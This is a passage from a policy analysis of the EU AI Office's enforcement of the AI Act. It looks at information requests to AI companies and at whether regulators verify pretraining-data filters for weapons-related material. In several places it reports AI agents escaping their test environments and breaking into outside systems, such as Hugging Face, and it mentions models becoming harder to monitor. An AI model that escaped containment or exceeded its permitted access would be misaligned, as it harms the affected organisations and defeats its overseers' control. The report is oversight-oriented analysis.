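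The later date, Saturday 29 August, may come from a LinkedIn post. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, wrote on LinkedIn that weekend about enforcing the Act. The requests were about a week old when the Commission confirmed them on 1 September.

### Two sets of questions

Virkkunen has since said that requests about safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and requests about copyright and training data went to about 20, according to TVN24. That adds up to about 30, so the figure of "more than 30" almost certainly covers both sets. Borak and The Star use it that way, though Mondaq applies it to the copyright requests alone. A few companies may have received both, since Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk got "additional questions" about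 their safety duties under Article 55.

The safety questions cover security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models, according to Constantin's account of Virkkunen's October speeches in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Wright adds that the office reportedly asked how companies test for cybersecurity risks and what they do when a model escapes.

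The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined the office's informal compliance dialogues, according to Mondaq. The office asked them for the missing summaries and for details of how they comply with EU copyright rules.

The Commission hasn't published a list of recipients. Virkkunen confirmed to reporters that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, and Wright names Google DeepMind as another reported recipient. Some providers received nothing. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained this by saying the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers. Those companies may have described their filters in that dialogue, but there is no public record of it.

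### Did the office ask about filters?

The office may have learned about filters indirectly. A company that answered the questions on Article 55 might have listed its filter among its safeguards. Answers to the question about external evaluation could also show whether any outside expert saw training data, which the Code of Practice allows where appropriate. The copyright questions are less likely to have produced information about a weapons filter, because the template for the training summary doesn't require providers to describe one.

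The full text of the requests isn't public, so the office could have asked about filtering directly. We think this is unlikely, because Virkkunen has described the safety questions several times without mentioning filtering, and the lawyers who wrote about them didn't mention it either.

Her stated priorities are consistent with this. According to TVN24, she said that the risks are currently mainly about cybersecurity, and that biological weapons could be a challenge in the future. That order is understandable after a summer in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' systems. But it is badly suited to overseeing filtering, because if the office waits until biological risk is urgent before asking about filters, the models that pose the risk will already have learned whatever their filters let through.

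### The replies and the second round

On 9 November, eleven weeks after the office sent the requests, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered the safety questions and that the office was analysing the replies. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* also reports that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. She did not say how many companies in the copyright set had replied.

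The new questions concern agents that escaped from their test environments. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

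None of this concerns training data, but it shows the limits of relying on companies to report their own problems. According to Foo (2026), Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before the public heard of them. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that by November Virkkunen was saying the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A gap in a filter, unlike a break-in, has no victim who may notice and complain.

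Constantin cites a Euronews report that the Commission is "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. This probably means it is gathering information, because Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step in November. A month earlier, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had not established a breach or imposed a penalty.

Later reports don't suggest that this has changed. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November covers an open letter urging the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. The Commission must consult the AI Board before an evaluation. Uuk's account of the Board's 18 November meeting doesn't mention a consultation, though one might well be confidential. On 2 December, the Commission sent new requests to Google, Apple and Meta, but these were about "nudification" apps and came under the Digital Services Act, according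 to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

### Staff, experts and contractors

Of the AI Office's roughly 140 staff, the 40 or so in the AI safety unit mostly have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament (Agence Europe published her reply). For the ten or so companies in the safety set, that is about four people per company. Those four would have to read the company's Model Reports, follow up its incidents and assess every kind of systemic risk, from cyberattacks to chemical weapons. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, considers the office's staffing nowhere near enough, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

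The office can also draw on the scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June for their experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work in academia, so they can't replace full-time staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. The Commission called a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models, and the panel first met in person on 23 November.

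The panel's tasks include advising on evaluation methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The news site Verdict reports that the office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford. Mätzler describes his role as supporting the testing and evaluation of models.

Less is known about outside contractors. The European Commission mentions a call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety, one part of which covers the safety and security of AI agents. It mentions the tender only when discussing agents, so another part may or may not cover chemical and biological risk. A contractor who tests models for that risk might still never look at training data unless the contract includes it. The office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators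 should be, which led to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### The skills a filter check needs

Checking a filter takes several kinds of expertise, and the office seems to have more of some than of others. The last column is our estimate.

| Task | Expertise | Who could do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace files from collection to training | Data engineering | Probably the safety unit |
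| Draw the sample and estimate recall | Statistics | The safety unit or panel members |
| Decide which documents are hazardous | Virology, chemistry or nuclear physics | Probably outside experts |
| Test or retrain the model | Machine learning | The safety unit, panel members or contractors |
| Keep hazardous files safe | Information security | The safety unit |

The third task is probably the bottleneck. A cybersecurity expert can protect a collection of virology papers but can't judge which of them would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Some panel members may be able to judge this, though the Commission's description of their experience doesn't mention biology.

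Checking filters would take few specialists, however. In the earlier example, software reduced a sample of 600,000 documents to between about 600 and 5,600 for an expert to read, which would take 20 to 190 hours at two minutes each. If two virologists independently labelled 5,600 documents for each of ten companies, each would need about a working year. Filters for chemical and nuclear material would require other specialists, and somebody would have to spot-check the documents that the software cleared. The total is still a handful of people, so the office's size doesn't explain why it couldn't check any filters.

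Access may cause longer delays than staffing. The New Indian Express reported that it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders, and that an EU official told the news agency AFP this could happen again. Similar orders could delay access to an American company's weights or training data, even if EU law clearly entitled the Commission to see them.

### Why an employee may be the likeliest source

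An employee may be able to expose a false claim about a filter without any of this expertise, because employees have information that outsiders normally don't. Engineers know which files they ran through the filter, and they may remember measuring its recall on artificial documents. They may also have seen disappointing, unpublished results from comparison models.

The office's anonymous whistleblower tool is designed for such people and accepts reports in any EU language, according to Help Net Security. Companies that build on a model have a different channel, which doesn't offer anonymity. They have to send a signed form, explain why they qualify to complain, and make a reasoned case.

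Some people in the industry are willing to speak up. Wright reports that more than 1,200 employees of the major AI companies signed an open letter in the summer calling on the US government to develop ways to slow AI development until safety measures catch up. But reporting one's own employer is much riskier than signing a letter with a thousand colleagues. A detailed report could reveal who wrote it, and EU whistleblower protections may be of little use to an engineer in California who loses their job.

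The engineer may also not know that anyone has made a false claim. Model Reports are confidential, and a company needn't circulate them internally. The engineer who knows that the filter skipped the final phase may never read the Model Report in which the company claimed that the filter covered all the data, and the compliance officer who wrote that report may never see the logs. Someone who has seen both the Model Report and the logs is the most likely to alert the AI Office.

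The office could make that more likely by inviting reports about safeguards that don't match their descriptions, and giving a missed training phase as an example. An engineer then wouldn't need to know what the company had told the office, because the office could compare the engineer's account with the Model Report.

### What confidentiality hides

Even a successful check might leave no public trace. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, declined to give details of the information that the AI Act had already forced companies to provide, according to The New Indian Express. Panel members have each signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission. If a company announces that it filtered weapons-related text out of its training data, an outsider can't tell which of these things happened:

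- the office never asked about the filter;
- it asked, and accepted the answer without checking it;
- its experts sampled the data and found the claim accurate;
- it found a problem and resolved it privately with the company.

Mondaq expects that the office may sometimes publicise enforcement measures against specific providers. The public might therefore hear about a serious failure, but it still could not tell an unchecked claim from one that passed a check.

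This weakens the incentive to filter well. A company that measured its filter's recall on real documents and let inspectors verify the result would get no public credit from the AI Office. A competitor with a careless filter could make the same announcement and look just as responsible. Customers who wanted the safer model would have to rely on whatever evidence the companies chose to publish.

Secrecy also protects the office from criticism. If a filter turned out in 2029 to have missed thousands of virology protocols, members of the European Parliament would struggle to learn from the public record whether the office had looked for the problem and failed to find it or had never looked.

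The office could reduce both problems without revealing any company's secrets. Once a year, it could publish how many Model Reports relied on a filter, how often it asked for the filter's recall, and how often its experts examined the data or the logs. It could also say what kind of check it made.

A reasonable argument against publishing such figures is that if the office announced it had inspected no filters, companies would conclude that a false claim was unlikely to be exposed. But withholding the figures would probably keep the public uninformed for longer than the industry, because companies can tell each other what the office has asked them, and a law firm with several model providers as clients can see roughly what it asks.

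### Cooperation or pressure

Before the duties for general-purpose models took effect in 2025, the Commission said the AI Office would spend the first year working closely with providers to help them comply, especially those that followed the Code, according to the news site EUbusiness. Mätzler found the office's approach during that year "very cooperative" and regards the August requests as the end of the grace period. Virkkunen told ECO and other Portuguese outlets that enforcement always begins with requests for information. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that corrective orders would probably outnumber large fines in the first year, as they did under earlier EU rules on data protection and cybersecurity.

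Filtering gives the Commission a good reason to favour cooperation, because a fine can't remove hazardous knowledge from a model, while a company that trusts the office may discuss its next filter before training starts. The company might also let inspectors see a sample of its training data, which the Commission would struggle to compel. Cooperation has already produced some offers of access. According to the radio station KFGO, Regnier told reporters earlier in 2026 that OpenAI had proactively offered access, while talks with Anthropic hadn't reached that stage.

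Critics think the Commission is moving too slowly for the risks. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, calling current safeguards against AI threats "entirely inadequate". The criticism most relevant to filtering is in the open letter that Uuk describes, from three civil-society groups with the support of Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. Its signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, such as claims about computing power and evaluation results, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The same argument applies to a filter's recall, which is at least as hard to check from outside.

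Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament also argue that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected because they don't apply to research, testing and development. Regnier disagrees and says the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The dispute matters less for filtering than for escaped agents, because the Act clearly applies to what a provider tells the AI Office about a model it is placing on the market.

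The Commission has handled the agent incidents as its supporters would hope, with each step building on the previous one, though its approach may yet prove too slow. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. According to the Euronews report that Constantin describes, the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. It then asked more specific questions in November.

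There is no public sign that the office has taken the first step on filtering. It could do this without hiring anyone by asking the ten or so companies in the safety set whether they filtered their pretraining data for weapons-related material, how they defined that material, what recall they measured and on which documents. A company that had never measured recall would have to say so. The office could then send its few specialists to the companies whose safety case depends most on a filter.
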